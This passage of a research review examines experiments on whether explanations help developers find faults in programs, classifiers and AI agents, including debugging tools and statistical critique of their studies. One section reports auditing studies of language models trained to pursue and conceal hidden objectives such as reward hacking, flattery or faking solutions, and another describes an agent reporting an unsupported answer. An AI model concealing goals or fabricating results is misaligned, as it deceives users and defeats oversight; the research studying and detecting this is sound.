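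When the explanation was faithful, doctors rated the model 1.81 points higher if the highlighting was in the medically relevant place. This makes sense, because they have good reason to distrust a model that relies on the wrong part of the lung. But highlighting the relevant place also raised ratings by 1.11 points when the score indicated that the explanation was unfaithful, even though the highlighting then revealed very little about the model. One doctor wrote that the highlighted picture mattered more than any score.

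Han and colleagues conclude that people without the relevant knowledge, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of four comparisons between faithful and unfaithful explanations was statistically significant in this group.

Developers who debug agents know how software usually fails, so, like the doctors, they may accept a diagnosis because it names a familiar fault. Unlike the doctors, they normally lack a reliable score for how faithful the diagnosis is.

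About half of the studies in Rong and colleagues' catalogue that compared explanations with no explanations or placebos found that explanations increased trust, and the other half could not confirm it. The results may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Rong and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural measures, and advise against relying on a single question.

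### Trust in coding agents

Researchers who study developers have been slow to adopt these distinctions. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering venues from 2022 to 2024 and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust, and one used an established model of it. Some studies of coding assistants treated a high acceptance rate as trust, and several of these studies had authors at companies that want developers to adopt such tools.

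Acceptance is easy to measure because the software can log it. However, *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) rejects it as a measure of trust and uses questionnaires and written answers instead. One reason is that programmers often get code by chatting with the assistant, so there is no single moment at which they accept or reject a suggestion. The same is true of a diagnosis, because a developer may read it, take one idea from it, ignore the rest and open the trace.

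Baltes and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call "trust laundering". A developer may accept output that she doubts because she expects the tests or a colleague's review to catch any mistake. Her acceptance then reflects her trust in those checks. Questionnaires have the opposite weakness, because ticking "agree" carries no risk. Baltes and colleagues still consider behavioural measures useful for comparing different presentations of the same suggestions. A randomised experiment on explanations makes this kind of comparison, and time pressure and faith in the tests should be about equal across its groups.

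Stated trust is a poor predictor of behaviour. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners to compare how they review code changes written by people and by AI. About 65% reported less initial trust in the AI's changes. If they still had doubts at the end, 44% would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's. But Rahman, Alam and colleagues also describe an experiment from *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. Developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

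Both results may be accurate, since the survey covered whole contributions and the experiment covered small revisions. But a trust questionnaire would not have shown that complex code made developers accept more mistakes.

The order and wording of questions can also exaggerate a difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that reviewers were less willing to accept changes without further explanation when AI had written them than when a person had. This held for all eight types of change in the survey, even when the automated tests had passed. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. The question about AI always came after the one about people and specifically mentioned explanation from a human, so the paper treats these gaps as upper limits.

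In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), 36% of respondents said they often trusted their tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. People who used AI more reported somewhat more trust, but not more worry about relying on it too much. Experience may teach people that agents are reliable, or people who trust agents may use them more. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether the 36% are wrong to trust their tools more than themselves, since some of them may be worse programmers than their agents.

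A researcher who calls reliance excessive has to say what harm it does. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI and pairs it with a test of how well they understand the system they submit. Its worked example counts an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to partially correct answers, as good enough understanding. A different threshold would classify different people as over-reliant, and a company that only wanted working code might not care about understanding. For explanations of failures, the natural test is whether the developer found the true cause.

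How much to trust an agent's output also depends on whether someone checks it before it is used. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a patch that a developer reads before accepting with an identical one that an agent commits without review. A subtle mistake in the unreviewed patch may go unnoticed until the software fails in use, so relying on it requires stronger evidence. Diagnoses that are right 80% of the time may be good enough for a developer who will check them, but not for a repair agent that acts on them overnight. A trust score measured when developers check the output would therefore not apply when an agent acts on it unchecked.

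### The case for ratings

Ratings can still reveal problems that performance scores miss, such as a tool being too tiresome to use regularly. Participants in an experiment have the explanation in front of them and a reason to read it, but developers at work can ignore it. If developers opened the invented tool from earlier for only a third of their failures because they found it tiresome, it would help them find about 6 more causes per 100 failures instead of 18. A satisfaction rating might have given some warning of this, although it is far from a perfect predictor of adoption. Baltes and colleagues note, for example, that many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

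Ratings can also measure effort, which a count of finished tasks misses. Developers may make as many repairs in an hour with one tool as with another, yet find one of them exhausting. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They reported a lighter workload overall but still found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

The same survey asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, observable or reversible. Designers could act on these answers right away, whereas they could infer from a low acceptance rate only that something was wrong.

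Self-reports can reveal careless reliance if the questions are about specific habits. In the survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. A general question about trust would probably have revealed neither pattern.

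## Experiments in which the fault was known in advance

To measure how many more faults developers find with an explanation than without one, a researcher needs failures whose causes she already knows. She can plant a fault, for instance by swapping two column descriptions in the sales file so that the agent adds up the wrong column, or use a real failure that someone has already traced and fixed.

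*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two versions of this design. In the first, participants see the predictions of a model with a known bug, with or without explanations, and try to identify the wrong reasons behind them. In the second, they see explanations of two models that perform about equally well, one of which has a bug, and say which model they prefer. A participant who distrusts every model would seem perceptive in the first version, but the second would still require her to choose between the buggy model and the other one.

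Most experiments of this kind were done before developers had language-model agents to debug. The ones below on ordinary programs date from 2009 and 2011, and those on predictive models from 2018 to 2022. Their tools are old, but the ways people used and misused them may well carry over to agents.

### Ordinary programs

Programmers usually start debugging by guessing which code caused the fault, and they usually guess wrong. The Whyline, a tool for Java programs, lets them start from the symptom instead. It records a run of the program. The developer goes to the moment when something went wrong, clicks on the faulty output and picks a question, such as why a line on the screen is black. The tool then works backwards through the recording and shows the events that produced the output, with the code for each. In a painting program that mixed colours wrongly, two such questions led to the code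 that used the green slider for the blue part of the colour.

In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers (2009) tested the Whyline on 20 master's students in software engineering. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used the same interface with an ordinary debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines and steps through it. Everyone worked on two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program that none of them knew. They had 30 minutes per bug to find the cause and recommend a change. The project had already fixed both bugs, so Ko and Myers could compare the participants' answers with the actual repairs.

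The first task was to remove an unwanted checkbox, which meant finding the code that created it. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three people in the comparison group, and the Whyline users took about half as long. In the second task, a menu left out classes that shared a name with another class. Four Whyline users solved it, and nobody in the comparison group did.

The Whyline also seems to have helped people recognise the fault when they saw it. Its users took less time to decide that they had found the buggy code, and they were generally right. People with the ordinary debugger often read the buggy code and dismissed it as unimportant. The Whyline was still better at locating a bug than at explaining what was wrong, because it had no information about what the program was supposed to do. Eight of its ten users praised it without being asked, but only four of the ten solved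 the second bug, so at least four of those who praised it had not.

The comparison group may have been at a disadvantage because neither group could edit the program, and changing the code to see what happens is a common way to debug. The size of the benefit is also very uncertain, because the study had only ten people per group and two bugs.

Two years later, *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) reported a much weaker result with a different kind of help. The tool in the study used Tarantula, which compares the lines of a program that run in passing and failing tests and ranks them by how suspicious they look. Clicking a line in the ranked list opened it in the code.

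Twenty-four graduate students had 30 minutes to work on each of two faults. In a version of Tetris, a square block rose when the player rotated it. The other fault was in NanoXML, a library that reads a common type of data file, which reported that two matching tags did not match. Each student had the ranked list for one fault and only the standard tools of Eclipse, a programming environment, for the other.

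| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the ranked list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the list were clearly faster on Tetris (8:51 against 14:28), but the list gave them no advantage on the harder NanoXML fault. Even the Tetris result needs caution, because Parnin and Orso chose these ten by their performance in the experiment, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike.

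With ten more students, Parnin and Orso tested whether the faulty line's rank mattered. They raised it from 83rd to 16th place for NanoXML and lowered it from 7th to 35th for Tetris. Neither change had a significant effect, though ten people may be too few to detect one. Rank may matter less than expected because people often did not recognise the fault when they saw it. According to the activity logs from the main experiment, ten people clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped using the tool there. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average.

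This is probably the main reason the Whyline helped more. Its answers connected the code to the symptom event by event. The ranked list gave only locations, and many participants asked for some explanation of why a line was on it. For an agent, "step 14 is suspicious" would be the equivalent of the list, while an explanation that traces the wrong column from step 14 to the final total would be closer to the Whyline.

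The two experiments differ in other ways, so they can't settle the point. Parnin and Orso's programs had only 2,400 and 4,400 lines, so there was less searching for a tool to save. Their comparison group had a full set of ordinary tools. The NanoXML failure also came with an error message listing the code that had been running, so everybody already had a place to start.

Parnin and Orso also found that quite a few students without the list stopped the block from rising by changing the code that rotates blocks, without correcting the wrong setting that caused the problem. Nobody who used the list for this fault did this. A researcher who checked only whether the symptom had gone would have counted these patches as successes and missed a difference between the groups. Likewise, a developer could tell her agent to use column 5 in this one sales file, which would correct the total for that file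 but not for the next one.

### Models that classify and predict

An image classifier has no faulty line to click on, so researchers plant faults in its training instead. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's answers, and heat maps that coloured the parts of each picture that supposedly mattered most to the answer. They then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale.

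One model was sound, and the others had known defects, such as wrong labels in the training data or backgrounds that gave away the answer. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the type of heat map, but overwhelmingly because its answers were wrong, which they could see without any heat map. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 for the three types of heat map. Most participants noticed that the heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

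A planted fault therefore tests the explanation only if the fault is hard to spot in the output. A negative sales total would alert any developer, whatever explanation came with it. The study also needed a comparison group without heat maps, because nobody can tell from ratings of 2 and 3 whether the maps helped a little or not at all.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added such a group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer but has nothing to do with the task, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model, again rated image classifiers. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on such a pattern. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat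 maps, scores for how much the model depended on named visual concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

| Median rating (1 to 5) | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

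Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, where 3 means undecided. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know what to look for. With a warning, only concept scores led people to reject the model. People shown the influential training images doubted the faulty model no more than the sound one.

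The warning also lowered the sound model's rating in two of the four rows. People who were told about possible problems but saw only predictions rated the sound model below the faulty one. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, but here a general warning seems to have made people warier without making them much better at judging the models, which an experiment with only faulty models would not have shown.

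Heat maps themselves can cause false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by computer, the maps often highlighted the suspicious feature even in models that did not rely on it. It is less clear how pessimistic to be about such methods in general. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a computational study, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, but people may not notice what a computer can detect in an explanation.

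A correct explanation can also distract people from an error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some participants could also see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers knew from this formula where the model would fail, and included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

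In the first experiment, people who saw a simple version of the formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so the explanation improved their understanding as measured by forward simulation. But for the odd apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment replicated this with lower prices.

The effect vanished in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared for participants who got a message that the apartment had an unusual mix of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the formula had overloaded people, who then overlooked the bathrooms. Unlike the general warning in the image study, the message identified which case was odd and why. A debugging tool might similarly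 display a note that the total is far below last quarter's, next to an otherwise accurate account of the agent's steps.

### A game-playing agent

An agent makes a series of decisions, so a person looking for its faults has to search through them as well as judge them. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied this task with an agent that played a strategy game. The agent, which was not a language model, chose moves by predicting what would happen after each option and how likely it was to win. Its explanation was a diagram of some of these predictions.

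The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. All of them saw the same diagrams and looked for problems in the agent's reasoning at two points in a game. Participants chosen by coin toss also followed After-Action Review for AI, a procedure adapted from the US Army's method for reviewing its own decisions. They had to write down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change. They also had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found.

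Khanna and colleagues knew of ten bugs in the diagrams. They had collected these from the agent's natural mistakes and exaggerated the ones that were too small to notice easily. In one bug, the agent predicted two new soldiers of one type in the next round, although it had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round.

| | With the review procedure | Without it |
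|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known bug | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of bugs that people found. Their reports were also somewhat more accurate, so they were not just reporting more of everything. (Khanna and colleagues say that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio.) They still missed more than three quarters of the bugs, even though they had the evidence in front of them and no other task.

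Since everyone had the diagrams, the experiment can't show whether the diagrams were useful. It shows that how people go through an explanation can make a large difference. An explanation that comes with a good routine for going through it could therefore beat a better explanation without one. A researcher who gave the routine to only one group would wrongly attribute its effect to the explanation.

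The accuracy figures may understate how well participants did. The agent was real and may have had faults beyond the ten on the list, but participants got no credit for finding them, even though the instructions defined a problem as anything the participant thought was one. The same difficulty affects any system complicated enough to have unknown faults, including language-model agents.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

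In 2025, Samuel Marks and others used the planted-fault design on a language model. They trained it to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training by unintended means), and to conceal this objective when asked about it. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call such a contest an auditing game and report that three of the four teams found the objective.

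This was a harder test than the dog photographs, because the teams had to work out whether anything was wrong and, if so, what. It shows that people with suitable tools can uncover a planted objective, but four teams are far too few to rank the tools. The game is also hard to repeat, because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour and succeeded if any was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

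With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models' answers described faults the models did not have.

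The tool most relevant to developers supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations with the target model. With these summaries the investigator did slightly worse overall (30.9%), but they helped a lot with some hidden behaviours and hurt a lot with others. One hidden behaviour was agreeing with users even when they were wrong. The investigator found it in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. Another was withholding information from users who might harm animals. The investigator found this in only 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. A developer who reads a summary of a trace may likewise stop looking for anything it leaves out.

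Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but misread it. One model became increasingly peppy during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the general problem that a tool can bring up the right evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Parnin and Orso's students had a similar problem when they clicked on the faulty line and moved on.

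An AI investigator is only a substitute for developers, though. It can read 50 summaries without getting tired, and it doesn't know the system's history, so the tools that helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most may not help developers most.

### Planted faults and natural ones

How researchers plant a fault can affect which tools look good. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described each behaviour and others on example conversations that demonstrated it. They also gave the models weaker or stronger training against confessing. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone. Testing only on the easiest combination would have led to recommending several tools that do harm on others.

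Even the hardest of these faults may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely through the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations on faults that nobody had planted. They first looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to a large collection of mostly real user prompts, then changed the prompts to find the causes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that included a function for picking random numbers, and it misstated the range of the numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had caused the mistake. The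 renaming tested the cause of a natural fault, in much the same way as correcting step 14 and letting the run continue.

Karvonen and colleagues then had another AI model predict whether a change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. This predictor could use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. Tools of all three kinds had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

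This is a reason not to rely on planted faults alone, but the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed. In the audits, the investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour, while here the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge what caused it. A tool could easily help with the first task and not the second. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the change targeted. But when the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated this in only 0.6% of cases. Like the ranked list of suspicious lines, they contained relevant items but not the connection between them.

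Researchers can use real bugs with known repairs instead of planting faults, as Ko and Myers did, but these bugs are also a selected sample, because someone has already found them and the researcher has usually picked ones that fit into half an hour. Both experiments on ordinary programs used only two faults, as did a later test of AgentStepper, a debugger for agents. More participants would make the results for those faults more precise but would reveal little about other faults.

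Participants also know there is something to find. Khanna and colleagues told participants at the start that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. This could bias the measured benefit of an explanation in either direction. If participants who have only the trace search it harder than they would at work, they will find faults they would otherwise have missed, and the explanation will seem to add less than it would in practice. If participants who have the explanation read it more carefully than they would at work, it will seem to add more.

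## Laboratory studies of tools for inspecting and rerunning agents

The Whyline helped programmers search a recorded run, but they still had to diagnose the problem themselves. Two recent tools offer similar help with agents. AGDebugger lets a developer rewind a team of agents and rewrite a message, and AgentStepper shows a coding agent's run step by step. Neither identifies what went wrong, so a study of such a tool measures how well people find the cause themselves when they have easier access to the run.

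### AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger in two parts. In the first, six people each studied two failed runs by the same team of five agents. In one run, the agents had to answer the question about the 1977 baseball season. In the other, they had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. Each participant had 15 minutes per run, with the full tool for one and a reduced version for the other. The reduced version showed the messages but could not reset the agents and had no overview diagram. Participants had to describe the errors they found and suggest fixes.

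Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions equally good with both versions, though they give no scores. Five of the six participants still preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages and rerun the agents. Participants read for about ten of the 15 minutes before their first edit, so the extra features had little time to improve their descriptions. They may be right that the full tool would help them more on a longer job, but the experiment didn't test that.

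In the second part, eight new participants tried to steer the agents to the right answer. Each worked on one of the two questions for 30 minutes with the full tool and started with a list of the errors the first six participants had found. Two of the eight succeeded. On average, participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.1 each for the overview diagram and the ability to send new messages.

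A rating of 4.9 and a success rate of 25% can both be accurate. The agents failed these questions consistently, so the goal was hard, and participants said that editing messages taught them how the agents worked. However, this part had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether nobody would have succeeded without resets or whether two of eight might have succeeded just by restarting the agents with a better prompt.

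Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. Nobody changed the agents' settings, such as their standing instructions, apparently for fear of breaking something. This limits what the study can show about utility, because editing a message fixes only one run. To get later questions right too, a developer still has to turn a successful edit into a change to the agents themselves.

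### What a rerun can show about a cause

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can read a finished trace and tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. In the sales example, the timeout and the wrong column both come before the wrong total. A developer can test whether the column caused the error by rerunning the agent from step 14 with only the column corrected and comparing the new total with the original.

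This reasoning requires the two runs to differ only in the edit, but restoring an agent exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored several copies of each snapshot. The copies behaved like one another in all 24 situations tested, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

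This experiment used a fixed script in place of a model, and the final result was the same every time, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. AGDebugger's reset is approximate by design. For the web-browsing agent, it restores the page address and scroll position, but not everything else in the browser's memory. It also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as an email already sent.

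A bigger problem is that agents behave differently from run to run, even from the same starting point. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents. Results varied even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. So on about 37% of tasks, five attempts would be expected to include both successes and failures. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another.

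Rerunning an agent is less likely to succeed by chance on harder tasks. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs by teams of agents and restarted each task from the beginning without guidance. Only 6.9% succeeded within three attempts. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

They also describe a rerun that passed the automatic check even though the original problem remained. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents had failed to get the weather data. On the rerun, the agents still had no data but answered 30%, citing general historical patterns.

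A developer can easily mistake a lucky rerun for a successful repair. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds on 20% of reruns without any edit, and the developer makes an edit that has no effect. A single rerun will seem to confirm her diagnosis 20% of the time. If she tries five useless edits and runs each once, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Several participants in the AGDebugger study made five edits.

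Repeating each edit reduces the risk of validating a wrong diagnosis by chance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated AGDebugger's procedure in *DoVer* by having a language model propose the diagnoses and edits. They ran each edit three times and counted the diagnosis as validated only if at least two runs succeeded. In the example above, a useless edit would pass this test about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). With five useless edits, there is still a 42% chance that at least one would pass.

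A failed rerun is ambiguous too, because the agents may not have followed the edit. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues therefore counted a diagnosis as refuted only if the agents had followed the edit in at least two of the three runs and still made little progress. Depending on the set of tasks, 29% to 67% of their results were inconclusive. Participants in the AGDebugger study also had trouble getting agents to follow their edits, and one resorted to writing instructions in capital letters.

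The best safeguard is to rerun the agent without the edit as well. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a test of how well models diagnose failures. It restores the run to the chosen step and lets the agent continue five times with the corrected action and five times with its original action, which it calls a placebo. It then subtracts the second success rate from the first. Subtracting the placebo rate can matter a lot. When the study restored failed runs to a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any edit.

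In one case, an agent handling a customer's complaint failed because of a missing or incomplete email. Most of the models corrected the email at step 43, and typically all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five without the change. A developer who ran only the edited version would conclude that this edit was useless, when it may have done harm. With five runs on each side, though, the difference could easily be chance.

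Even an edit that works reliably may reveal little about the original fault. One of the two successful AGDebugger participants told the agents to sort the table of baseball statistics before reading off the answer. The success of that edit supports the diagnosis that the web agent had misread the table. The other participant told the agents to solve the problem with code instead of looking it up on the web, which avoided the fault without identifying it. Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that success after an edit may be luck, and recommend running the same edit several times.

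### AgentStepper

Hutter and Pradel (2026) built AgentStepper for agents that write and repair software. It shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. Another model summarizes each message in a sentence, and the developer can open the full text. AgentStepper also records what changed in the code after every tool call, so the developer can see the files as they were at any point in the run.

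AgentStepper also lets a developer pause a live agent and edit its messages, but participants in the user study only looked at finished runs. The study therefore compares ways of reading a trace and provides no evidence about rerunning agents.

Six of the twelve participants used AgentStepper. The other six had the agents' console output and log files, which they all opened in the code editor VS Code. The first task was to understand a run in which SWE-Agent added a feature to a personal finance program and then got stuck repeating the same edit. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about the run. They then had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the programs that run other agents. One bug kept RepairAgent from applying its changes to the code, and the other kept ExecutionAgent from connecting to the isolated environment where it was supposed to run tests.

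| | AgentStepper | Log files |
|---|---|---|
| Median score for understanding the run | 67% | 64% |
| Found the RepairAgent bug | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Found the ExecutionAgent bug | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Average frustration over the three tasks (out of 7) | 2.4 | 5.4 |

*(Hutter and Pradel left one AgentStepper user out of the bug tasks because that person already knew both agents.)*

On the first task, people's impressions were again better than their results. AgentStepper users scored only three points higher on the questions, but they felt significantly more successful and reported significantly less effort. A tool that helps people reach the same understanding with less effort is useful, but a developer who feels more successful without understanding more may stop checking sooner.

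The RepairAgent bug was hard to find in the logs because they contained a false statement. While trying to fix a Java library, the agent called a tool to change the code. The tool returned a success message, but the files stayed the same. A developer who believed the message would look for the fault in the agent's proposed fix, even though it had never been applied. AgentStepper's record of the files showed that nothing had changed, and Hutter and Pradel credit this record with helping users notice the discrepancy.

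The useful evidence here was a comparison of the files before and after the call, which did not depend on the agent's own account or the tool's message. Even a clear summary of that message would probably have repeated its claim that the edit had succeeded.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the record of code changes, since AgentStepper users also had the summaries and the two-column layout. Hutter and Pradel think the summaries helped as well, and the results for the ExecutionAgent bug also suggest this. That bug concerned a failed connection, so the code changes were probably less informative, yet AgentStepper users did just as well on it.

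### How strong the evidence on the bugs is

Hutter and Pradel report that AgentStepper users did significantly better on both bug tasks. An exact calculation, which is not in their paper, doesn't support this for either task.

Eleven people looked for each bug and four found it. Suppose that the tool makes no difference, so the same four people would have found the bug in either group. There are 462 ways to choose which five of the eleven people get AgentStepper. Fisher's exact test counts how often each result would occur:

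| People who find the bug among the five AgentStepper users | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 (the actual result) | 84 |
| 4 | 7 |

The two-sided test adds up all results that are no more likely than the observed one, in either direction. That makes 84 + 7 + 21 = 112 of the 462 ways, so *p* = 112/462, or about 0.24. If AgentStepper made no difference, about one in four such studies would produce a result at least this unusual. Researchers usually call a result significant only if *p* is below 0.05.

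One of the six people using log files found the bug, so the p-value would have fallen below that threshold only if all five AgentStepper users had found it. If four of the five had found it, the p-value would have been 0.08. Planning the sample size in advance would have revealed this problem.

Hutter and Pradel used a different test, Mann–Whitney, which compares the ranks of scores in two groups. The usual approximation to this test gives a *p* of about 0.16 for a single bug. Combining the two bugs, which compares 6 of 10 attempts with 2 of 12, gives about 0.04. Perhaps the claim of significance comes from this combined comparison.

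Combining the attempts counts each person twice, so the test treats the data as coming from 22 people when there were only 11. Someone who is good at reading logs will tend to find both bugs, so their second success adds less information than a success by a new person would. Even with this error, which tends to make the evidence look stronger than it is, Fisher's test on the combined attempts gives p = 0.07.

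It would be better to score each person by how many of the two bugs they found. Three of the five AgentStepper users found each bug, so at least one found both. Hutter and Pradel mention that different people found the two bugs, but not how many found both. If two different people in the other group found one bug each, an exact test on the individual scores gives a *p* of about 0.045 if only one AgentStepper user found both bugs, and about 0.12 if two did, so the conclusion could depend on a single person.

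AgentStepper may still work. A rise from 17% to 60% would be a large improvement, and the difference was the same for two unrelated bugs. The result justifies a larger study, though it is weak evidence to use when choosing a debugger.

### Who took part, and for how long

All 14 people in the AGDebugger study came from Microsoft, where most of the tool's authors also worked. Nine were graduate students and five were research scientists. Of the eight who tried to steer the agents, two had never developed an agent and two had a lot of experience. Participants in the first part also knew which version was the new tool, and they may have rated it more generously because colleagues had built it. Knowing this is very unlikely to have helped them find the right answer.

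The AgentStepper participants were six computer science students, five of them in bachelor's programmes, and six doctoral candidates. Four of the twelve had no familiarity with language models. Hutter and Pradel assigned people to groups by background rather than purely at random. This balanced education and experience fairly well, but it couldn't balance traits they hadn't asked about, such as patience with log files.

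Both studies used sessions of about an hour. AgentStepper users got a three-minute explanation of a tool they had never seen and three minutes to try it, while the others could use an editor of their choice. With more practice, AgentStepper users might have done better. But the time limits may have favoured the tool, if people reading log files would have found the bugs given half an hour.

None of the AgentStepper participants had built the agents they were debugging, and knowledge of an agent's design seems to matter. Some AGDebugger participants gave the web agent a single instruction to visit several sites, which was reasonable, but the agent could handle only one action per instruction. Its developers would have known that. A developer who wrote RepairAgent would know which part of the program writes changes to the files, and might find the bug in a few minutes using only the logs. But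 she might also trust her own code, believe the success message and check that part last.

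## Laboratory studies of generated summaries and diagnoses

AGDebugger and AgentStepper mostly show a developer what her agents did and leave the diagnosis to her. In other tools, a model does part of the diagnosis by marking an action as failed, judging an agent's output or writing out the cause of the failure, and it may be wrong. If participants give better answers with such a tool, they may have understood the run better, or they may have copied text that happened to be right. If nobody has established the right answers, the participants' answers may only seem better.

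### More failures named

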